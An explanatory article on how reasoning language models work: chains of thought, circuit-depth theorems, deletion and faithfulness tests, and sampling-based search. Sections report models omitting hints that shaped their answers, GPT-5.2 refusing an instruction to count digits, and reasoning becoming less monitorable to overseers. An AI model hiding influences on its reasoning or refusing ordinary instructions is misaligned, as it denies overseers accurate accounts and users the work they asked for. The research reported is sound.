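# Language models that reason at length before answering: how they work and whether they can exceed human ability

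## What is a long-inference language model, and how does it differ from one that answers at once?

A long-inference language model generates a long stretch of intermediate text before it gives an answer. In that text, it splits the question into parts, works out partial results, checks some of them and sometimes switches approach. Most developers call these systems reasoning models, and examples include OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-5.6 family. An ordinary chatbot of 2022 began printing the answer to a sum straight away. A long-inference model may run for seconds or minutes, and sometimes far longer, before the user sees the first word.

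Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, uses "reasoning model" to mean a model that outputs an intermediate trace, working through the task step by step. The word "reasoning" suggests more than this definition requires, and Raschka compares it with "neural network", a term that nobody should read as a claim about brains. Whether the trace counts as reasoning is a separate question from whether it leads to right answers, which is also disputed. These models start out by imitating text that people wrote, and it is unclear how far extra computation at answering time can take them beyond the abilities of those people.

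### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare one, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. How the text is split into tokens can matter. When Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to add whole numbers in *Show Your Work*, they put a space between neighbouring digits so that each digit became its own token.

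Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of pieces that it can produce. One run of this computation is a forward pass. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it and then transforms the result. After the last layer the network gives each vocabulary entry i a score sᵢ, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

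pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding, which Nye and colleagues used in their programming experiments. At higher temperatures, two runs on the same question can choose different tokens and reach different answers. Any method that compares several attempts depends on this variation.

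A program around the network draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of fifty tokens takes fifty forward passes. Each pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the token is to work out.

The scores depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its layers. Nye and colleagues used models with between 2 million and 137 billion parameters. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each token in a very large body of text, mostly written by people, from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is −log p(the token that came next), averaged over the text. Pretraining is imitation in the sense that no network can achieve a lower average loss than one whose probabilities match the distribution that the text came from.

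After pretraining, developers post-train the model on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers and, for long-inference models, on the model's own attempts at problems with checkable solutions. This last method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards an attempt when an automatic check finds the answer correct. A base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, and it has usually had only pretraining.

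### One multiplication, two ways

When asked for 983 × 43, a model that answers at once has to write the digits of 42,269 from left to right, starting with the 4, with one forward pass for each token. It has nowhere to write down a carry, so all of the long multiplication must happen inside its layers.

Through written steps, the same model can split the problem into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and go on like this:

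| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| 900 × 40 = 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 80 × 40 = 3,200 | 39,200 |
| 3 × 40 = 120 | 39,320 |
| 900 × 3 = 2,700 | 42,020 |
| 80 × 3 = 240 | 42,260 |
| 3 × 3 = 9 | 42,269 |

Each line requires at most one easy multiplication and one addition of two numbers. The network takes every finished line as input when it generates the next, so the text serves as memory, and the network runs another forward pass for each token.

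The method fails if the model leaves out the running totals. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer transformer of about 10.6 million parameters that learned to write out the partial products for this same problem, but then had to add them all in one step. It calculated 900 × 40 correctly but gave a final answer of 43,992, which is off by 1,723. Models of this kind scored 0.0% on complete multi-digit multiplications, although they added two numbers almost perfectly. The paper attributes the failure to having too few layers to compute a sum of up to nine terms. This explanation is based on reading individual traces, though it is clear where the arithmetic goes wrong.

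Answering at once is hard to learn, but not impossible. According to a University of Chicago account of *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a model given standard training to answer directly gets less than 1% of products of two four-digit numbers right. The paper compares that model with one that started with written steps and gradually lost them during training until it answered directly. The second model succeeds. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), a 12-layer transformer with carefully arranged training data multiplies two 15-digit numbers without writing any steps. Both of these successful models needed special training for one operation. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), small transformers that write out the steps in a suitable format reach about 99.8% accuracy on multiplications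 of 8 to 13 digits.

Large general models can also solve a fair number of problems without intermediate steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer relatively easy competition maths problems immediately, and the model got 45% of them right.

### A sum over chains of thought

Call the question x, the answer y and the text between them z. That text is the chain of thought. For a model that writes a chain and then an answer, the probability of a particular answer is

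p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over every possible chain z. In words: take each chain that the model might write, multiply the probability of writing it by the probability that y follows it, and add up the results.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, build a training method on this formula. They treat the chain z as a latent variable, a quantity that affects the outcome but is missing from the data, which contain only questions x and answers y. They focus on the case in which each chain ends by stating its answer. The last factor is then 1 or 0, and p(y | x) is the total probability of all the chains that end in y.

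The left-hand side differs from the distribution that the same network gives when it has to answer at once, which corresponds to an empty chain and can be far worse. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), for a chain to help, p(y | x) must be harder to model directly than the two factors p(z | x) and p(y | x, z), so that one difficult inference becomes a series of easier ones. Long multiplication meets this condition, but a question about the capital of France hardly does.

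The sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different strings of a thousand tokens. An ordinary run samples one chain and reports the answer at its end, while search uses many chains. Suppose, for illustration, that chains ending in the correct answer, 42,269, hold 40% of the probability and that no wrong answer holds more than 10%. A single chain will be right 40% of the time, but the most frequent answer among a hundred chains will almost always be right. Voting does not help if the most probable answer is wrong. Phan and colleagues describe majority voting this way, as a sampling estimate of the most probable answer under the sum.

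A related measure, pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If one attempt in ten is correct on some problem, ten independent attempts will include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Picking it out from the ten requires a verifier, which is anything that scores a candidate answer or step, such as a test suite for a program, a proof checker, a trained model or a person.

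### Terms that are easy to confuse

A long-inference model generates its chain one token at a time, each from a forward pass, as its predecessors did. When critics and admirers say that these systems "only predict the next token", they correctly describe how every model named here generates text, but they describe only the pretraining part of its training. RLVR does not compare the model's tokens with anything that a person wrote. It makes chains more probable when their final answers pass the check, and Raschka notes that in DeepSeek's version the reward depended on the answer and its format, not on the content of the reasoning. An argument that imitation caps a model at human level is therefore about the training objective, and token-by-token generation is not evidence for or against it.

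Search can happen inside a chain of thought or outside it. In internal search, the model tries an approach, finds that it fails and turns to another, all within one chain. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's launch announcement for o1, claims that o1 does this, having learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to change approach when the current one isn't working. OpenAI hid the raw chains from users, apart from a handful of published examples.

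In external search, a program outside the model samples, scores, selects or extends many chains. OpenAI also used this method on the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians. It drew 1,000 samples per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, which raised o1's score from 74% with a single sample to 93%. For a programming olympiad, its system generated many candidate programs and chose 50 to submit based on their results on public tests and model-written tests, along with a learned score. Each sampled chain could contain its own false starts and corrections, so these results combined both kinds of search. A published score for "o1" is hard to interpret without knowing how many chains were used to produce it.

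Long inference also differs from a long horizon. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) uses "long-horizon" for models that can work autonomously for long periods on difficult, open-ended problems. Horizon describes the task, while inference length describes how much the model generates before answering. An attempt at a proof, with no tools, might take 50,000 tokens of intermediate text and end in one reply. Moving a firm's records into a new database might take thousands of small actions with little reasoning before each. The two often occur together, because a model on a long task can generate reasoning between its actions, but a model's success at the proof is weak evidence that it could move the records.

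### From scratchpads to effort settings

The practice is older than the papers about it. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list with dated entries, includes some from 2020 by users of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. One reports that it helped to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses, and another, from the message board 4chan, applies the technique to arithmetic.

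In 2021 Nye and colleagues argued that a transformer that must answer in one forward pass cannot adjust the amount of computation to the difficulty of the problem. They trained models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86. They trained the models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while larger models with one did steadily better. For evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% after fine-tuning. But with only 374 real Python problems to learn from, a model that predicted a program's output directly got 10% right, while one that wrote out the steps got 5%.

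In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt instead of training the model further. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27; after worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

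Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens alone explained the improvement. When the models printed a row of dots in place of the steps, accuracy was about the same as without any chain. Placing the reasoning after the answer did not help either, so the content of the steps mattered for the models of 2022. But in Redwood Research's test of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, meaningless filler before the answer raised the score from 45% to 51%. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models can produce a chain without worked examples if they are given the instruction "Let's think step by step".

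OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It learned to produce long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, whereas earlier chains had come from prompts or examples of written steps. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that day that o1 thinks for seconds and that the company wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks (quoted in *o1*, 2024). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. According to Raschka, it published details of how it used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which OpenAI had not done for o1.

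By 2026, users could set how much a model thought before answering. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.6, which comes in three sizes (Sol, Terra and Luna), for 9 July of that year, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on its community forum. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists six levels of reasoning effort for these models: none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max. A separate "pro" mode applies more model work to a request at the chosen effort level and returns one final answer.

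Raising the effort setting makes a run slower and usually longer. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI suggests low effort for customer-support chat and high effort for complex debugging, and advises developers to use xhigh only where their own tests show a clear benefit. At any given level, the models still generate fewer tokens on simple tasks. The reasoning may take from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The programming interface does not show these tokens, but OpenAI charges for them at the ordinary output rate, so a request that hits its token limit too early can cost money without returning a visible answer.

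The same network can serve as either kind of model, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page of programming documentation, states that GPT-5.1 performs no reasoning when the setting is "none", which was that model's default. Even then, it can write out steps in its visible answer if the user asks for them. OpenAI has since removed the "none" option from some of its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which rejects requests that use it.

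## Why can writing out steps solve problems that a single pass cannot?

A higher effort setting makes the network write more tokens, but every token still goes through the same layers with the same parameters. Any gain has to come from feeding each token into the next forward pass.

### Layers and dependent steps

Within a forward pass, each layer works on the output of the layer below it. If the second step of a calculation needs the result of the first, the network has to finish the first step in a lower layer and do the second in a higher one. A network with L layers can therefore do at most about L rounds of work that each depend on the one before. A longer question gives the network more positions to process in parallel but no more layers, which *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes as widening the computation without deepening it.

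Written tokens get around the limit because each one carries a result from the last layer back to the first, where the next pass can build on it. Results can't return to the first layer any other way, since each layer can read from earlier positions only what the layer before it produced. After T tokens, a piece of information may have gone through T passes in sequence. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this an increase in the transformer's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

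### Following five objects through a series of swaps

Suppose that five objects, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps them two at a time.

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 5 | D A E B C |
| 3 and 4 | D A B E C |

A model that writes the arrangement after each swap as a new row needs only the previous row and one swap to produce the next. Row 6,000 is no harder than row 6, so a network that can produce one row can produce any number of them, as long as it makes no mistakes.

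A model that answers in a single pass has no rows to look back at, but it can combine swaps in parallel. It can merge the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth, all at the same time, and then merge the results. Six swaps take three rounds of merging, 128 take seven, and a million take twenty. This requires far fewer layers than handling one swap per layer, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

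Some tracking problems have a shortcut. If a thousand instructions each either flip a lamp's switch or leave it alone, only the number of flips matters, and a network can count them in parallel. When the instructions swap objects, their order matters too. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, but the reverse order gives C A B. With up to four objects, the problem can still be broken into a fixed number of counting stages, but this fails with five. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, theorists widely conjecture that no circuit of fixed depth can solve the five-object problem for every length of list, even if it can count.

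He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task. Each input token stood for one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The model had to name the combined result, so a random guess had a 1 in 60 chance of being right. Models that wrote the running result after each token made no errors at any length up to 128 tokens, the longest tested. Without writing out these results, models kept track for about 8 tokens with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Their training had included the correct running result at every position, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain why they lost track.

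### What theorists have proved

The proofs compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way from an input to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results, which use a handful of complexity classes. In each class, a circuit's size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

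- AC⁰: problems for circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰: the same, with an added gate that checks whether most of its inputs are 1. This gate makes counting possible.
- NC¹: problems for circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows like log n. The swap problem belongs here, since its merging rounds grow at that rate.
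- L: problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n.
- P: problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n.

Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, but nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, or even than P. Results about what a single pass cannot do therefore usually assume that these classes differ, which almost everyone in the field believes.

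A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision, roughly enough to store a position in a text of length n. With a fixed number of bits, the limit drops to AC⁰.

Feng and colleagues applied this limit to school mathematics. Their first task is to evaluate an expression with brackets and the four basic operations, using whole numbers modulo a fixed prime so that every value is a single token. If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, then for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows polynomially with the input, there is some length of expression that the transformer cannot handle when it has to answer at once. If it writes out the simplified expression after each operation, a transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a fixed width can handle expressions of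 any length. Four layers are enough to solve systems of linear equations when the steps are written out. The total amount of work is modest, and Feng and colleagues stress that the obstacle is how poorly it divides into parallel parts.

Li and colleagues proved a more general theorem: a transformer with fixed precision that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, if the size of the vectors inside the network grows with log n, where n is the input length. Intuitively, the transformer can write the value of one gate per token, so the depth of the circuit no longer matters.

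Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how this power depends on the length of the chain. Write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps, and TIME(t(n)) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t(n) steps. Up to logarithmic factors on the right, they show that

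TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The left-hand side means that a chain can imitate a computer using one token per step. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. A transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. The right-hand side holds because an ordinary computer can carry out the transformer's forward passes, each of which attends to all the text so far.

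| Length of chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n steps | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n steps | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can track, including the swaps; nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The bound in the second row comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey and is tighter than Merrill and Sabharwal's, which was L. The positive results in the last two rows require an idealised form of attention, in which each head divides its weight equally among only the positions it selects, and a slight change to how numbers are rescaled between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation in practice.

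These theorems left open whether every increase in length lets a model solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that even a small increase in the exponent does, for chains at least as long as the input. For any reasonable length r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in any constant multiple of r(n) steps. Earlier theorems implied this only for a jump from t(n) steps to t(n)⁹. The proof pads the input with meaningless symbols. If a small increase gave no new power at one length, padding would extend that failure to longer and longer chains until it contradicted the earlier result. The paper makes assumptions about precision and attention similar to Merrill and Sabharwal's. The problems it proves to exist need not resemble anything a user would ask.

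### How many steps a problem needs

For particular problems, theorists have recently begun to prove minimum chain lengths. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, assume that the network can use only a limited amount of information for each token. Cut the text at any point. To produce the next token, the model may carry a fixed number of bits across the cut, plus a fixed number of earlier tokens that it looks up exactly. Under this assumption, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for three tasks:

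- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros;
- deciding whether two numbers earlier in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of some given number;
- deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.

Other problems need far fewer tokens. If each entry in a table points to another entry, the model can follow k pointers in a row by writing k tokens, however long the table is.

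Tomlinson and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 questions for each size and task. Without reasoning, accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning at any level, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. When they switched off the internal reasoning and limited the model to 50 or 100 words of visible working, it regained only part of the lost accuracy on the matching and path tasks. With 200 words it did almost perfectly. The model's internal reasoning was therefore longer than these tasks required, but any fixed limit on its length would eventually fail as inputs grew.

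*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* assumes instead that each attention head looks at exactly one position. According to Tomlinson and colleagues' summary of its results, multiplication, finding a median and parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) all need chains whose length grows at least in proportion to the length of the input.

Different problems are hard under the two models. Parity needs a long chain under hard attention but none under the limit on information. Comparing the number of ones and zeros needs a long chain under the limit on information, yet a TC⁰ circuit can do it with a single gate. A minimum chain length is therefore a property of a simplified transformer. GPT-5.2 fails to compare ones and zeros without reasoning, which suggests that the TC⁰ model overstates what real models can do on that task.

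### Possible weights and trained weights

All of these theorems concern what some setting of the parameters could do, not whether training will find that setting. The limits on a single pass also may not matter at practical sizes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. The theorem guarantees that a single pass fails on certain tasks with L dependent steps when H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of the vectors and p the number of bits per number. The 2026 paper notes that this bound applies only to astronomically long inputs. For one layer and a product H × d × p of only 10,000, the input would need at least 10⁶⁴ tokens.

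Trained models often fail on problems well within the proven limits. The models in the previous section struggled to learn long multiplication, even though it is in TC⁰ and so none of the TC⁰ results rule out answering in one pass. A study by He and colleagues included a 60-element task that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, unlike the five-object task. Their models without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128, because they had learned the part of the solution that depends on counting but not the rest.

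In another test, He and colleagues trained models to write down only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on. All of these models did no better than guessing. A lack of depth alone is unlikely to explain this, because a four-layer model without any chain could keep track of about 30 tokens in one pass. Training probably failed to find a way to take two steps at once when the chain left some out.

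Large models show the same gap. He and colleagues put the five-object task into words for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. Without a chain, no model named the right orientation more than 3% of the time, even after only four rotations. The theorems don't account for this result, because four rotations require just two rounds of merging and the models did equally badly on the tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. With a full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% right after four rotations and 29% after eight, although in principle the chain could have let it track any number of rotations.

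A model may also fail to use a method it can carry out. With its internal reasoning on, GPT-5.2 compared the number of ones and zeros almost perfectly. With it off, the model often refused Tomlinson and colleagues' instruction to count the digits one by one, or skipped the count and gave a wrong total.

Training on written steps often works. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on their two mathematical tasks and on two standard problems from algorithm textbooks. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those that learned from worked solutions solved the problems and handled inputs longer than any in training.

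### Facts that never appear together

The circuit theorems do little to explain why chains of thought also help on questions with two or three easy steps, since a network with dozens of layers has ample room for those steps in a single pass. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why Think Step by Step?*, trace this benefit to the training data. People tend to write about things that are close together in some way, so a text that mentions one fact usually mentions its neighbours and leaves out more distant ones.

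Suppose that weather reports link heavy rain (A) with a high river (B), and traffic reports link a high river with a closed bridge (C), but no text mentions both the rain and the bridge. A model that has to estimate p(C | A) directly has never seen the pair. It has little to go on except how often the bridge closes in general. A model that first writes down the state of the river can use two links that it has learned well. If C depends on A only through B, then

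p(C | A) = p(B | A) · p(C | B) + p(not B | A) · p(C | not B)

Suppose the river is high on 20% of all days and after 90% of heavy rains. The bridge closes on 80% of days when the river is high and on 10% of other days. The formula gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 that the bridge closes after heavy rain. The direct estimate tends towards the overall closure rate, which is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

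Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce this kind of error when the variables form a simple chain and each training sample contains only neighbouring variables. They then trained a language model on artificial data from more complicated networks of variables, leaving some variables out of each sample. Intermediate steps helped only when the variables that appeared together influenced each other directly. On this account, a step helps only if it connects facts that training has already linked. This explanation concerns what a model can learn from its data, so it is compatible with the circuit theorems, which concern what a model could compute with ideal parameters.

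### Removing, shuffling and replacing the chain

A model might write plausible reasoning steps but reach its answer some other way. One way to test for this is to change the steps before the model answers and see whether the answer changes.

He and colleagues prove that when the chain is replaced with something unrelated to its content, such as filler tokens or the question again, accuracy can't exceed the best that a fixed-depth circuit achieves on the task, which they call the task's ceiling. The theorem covers every transformer with a fixed number of layers and log-precision numbers, however it was trained. For the five-object task they put the ceiling at 1 in 60, which can be true only if TC⁰ differs from NC¹. In their small models, accuracy fell as predicted, from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, when filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain. Models trained by reinforcement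 learning with a reward only for the final answer fell to the same level.

They also tested open long-inference models on mathematics. They let each model finish its chain, edited the text and then forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. The models' remaining accuracy on MATH-500, between 13% and 33%, is roughly what they could achieve without a chain. Such large drops are unsurprising, since a model that must answer immediately without its chain is back to a single pass. They show that these models need a chain for most of the problems, but not how many of its sentences matter.

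Cutting the chain short gives a more detailed picture. For Qwen3-32B on the same AIME problems:

| Share of chain kept | Correct answers | Problems whose answer already appears in the kept text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The two columns rise together, which suggests that the model mostly finds the answer while writing the chain and then copies it out. If the model had the answer from the start and the rest of the chain only justified it, accuracy should have stayed high even when the chain was cut early.

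Shuffling whole sentences in the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The model had already written the sentences in order before they were shuffled, so this result only shows that, in the final step, the model can find the sentence that contains the answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the scrambled texts.

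In an earlier study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, inserted mistakes and substituted filler. These edits changed the model's answer on some tasks but had little effect on others. We would expect this from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because a model doesn't need its chain for a problem it can solve in one pass.

Redwood Research's test of Claude Opus 4.5 showed that filler sometimes helps. Filler adds positions at which the network can work in parallel, but it carries no result from one pass to the next. It can therefore help with problems that split into independent parts, but it can't replace the running arrangement in the swap problem.

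### What the chain leaves out

A chain can help a model solve a problem and still give a misleading account of why the model chose its answer. The theorem about replacing the chain requires its content to matter, but the text can still be inaccurate, incomplete or even unreadable.

Researchers usually test for omissions by planting a hint. They ask a question with and without the hint, select the cases where it changed the answer, and check whether the chain mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on long-inference models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using hints such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. The rate at which the models acknowledged a hint they had used was often below 20%. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised this rate at first, but it levelled off well short of full disclosure.

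This finding can be reconciled with the deletion tests. Following a hint takes one step, which the network can do in a single pass without writing anything down, but a long calculation has to store its intermediate results somewhere. Someone who reads the chain to oversee a model is therefore more likely to see the calculation than the influence of the hint, unless the model writes its results in a form that the reader can't interpret.

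### Iterating inside the network

Writing text is only one way to get more sequential steps out of a fixed set of layers. A looped transformer sends its internal numbers, called activations, through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Running four layers ten times gives a depth of forty layers with the parameters of four. Other models feed the final vector of one pass directly into the next instead of turning it into a token. Researchers call both methods latent reasoning.

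These methods can carry more information from one step to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more. In the swap problem, a looped model can also still merge swaps in parallel, so about twenty rounds could handle a million swaps that would otherwise take a million written rows. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest looped transformers as a possible way to avoid having to write long chains.

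He et al. show that any fixed number of latent steps has the same depth limit as a single pass, so the number of steps has to grow with the input, as it does for a written chain. The limit also applies to a model that has gradually learned to multiply without written steps, since it now answers in one pass. Latent steps are also harder to train from human examples, because people leave behind written working but no record of suitable activations, and an overseer has no text to read.

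OpenAI says the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is less monitorable than before, meaning that it gives an overseer less help in working out what the model is doing. The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* advertises an exclusive report that a technique in Astra has raised security concerns. Neither claim establishes that Astra reasons in its activations, since a chain of thought can also become harder to monitor because it is shorter or more cryptic.

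## How does searching over many candidate chains raise the score?

External search gives a model more chances to reach the right answer, but it can still fail if no chain reaches it, or if one does but the program picks a chain with a wrong answer.

### The chance that at least one attempt is right

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At least one succeeds with probability

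1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.05, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 51% for 14 attempts, 90% for 45 and 99% for 100. Doubling a small number of attempts almost doubles this chance, but the gains shrink as it approaches 100%.

The formula applies to a single problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting a benchmark's average accuracy into it gives too high a score. Suppose a model solves each problem in half of the benchmark 10% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy is 5%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each problem will solve 99% of them, but they will solve only 50%.

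Problems in real benchmarks range more smoothly from easy to hard, and Roberts and colleagues model this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, the expected pass@k is 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b), where B is the Beta function. With a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the average p is again 5%, and the expected score is about 71% at 100 attempts and 97% at 10,000. Most of the problems still unsolved after the first hundred attempts have a very small p, so each further gain takes many more samples.

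Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this growth on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. To estimate pass@k from N samples of which c are correct, they used

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. With 2 correct samples out of 10, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 49%, which is too low on average.

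| Task and model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Contest programming (CodeContests), Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |

On SWE-bench Lite, the best system of the time solved 43% of problems in a single attempt. Making more attempts doesn't always help. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

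For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit pass@k with the curve exp(a·kᵇ), where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly for formal proofs.

A high pass@k on MATH can overstate how well a model reasons, because a sample counts as correct whenever its final answer matches, even if the reasoning is wrong. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains with correct final answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written for school word problems, and judged over 90% of them sound. They did not do this check for Pythia-160M, a far weaker model, which could have guessed some short numerical answers by chance in 10,000 tries. Researchers also dispute what rare successes show about a model's abilities before reinforcement learning, as discussed later.

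### Attempts that differ from one another

Sampling at a higher temperature changes the wording of an attempt more readily than its main idea. Suppose that a model chooses approach A, which never works, 95% of the time and approach B, which works half the time, 5% of the time. Each attempt then has a 2.5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is only 40%. If a program assigns ten of the twenty attempts to approach B, that chance rises to 99.9%.

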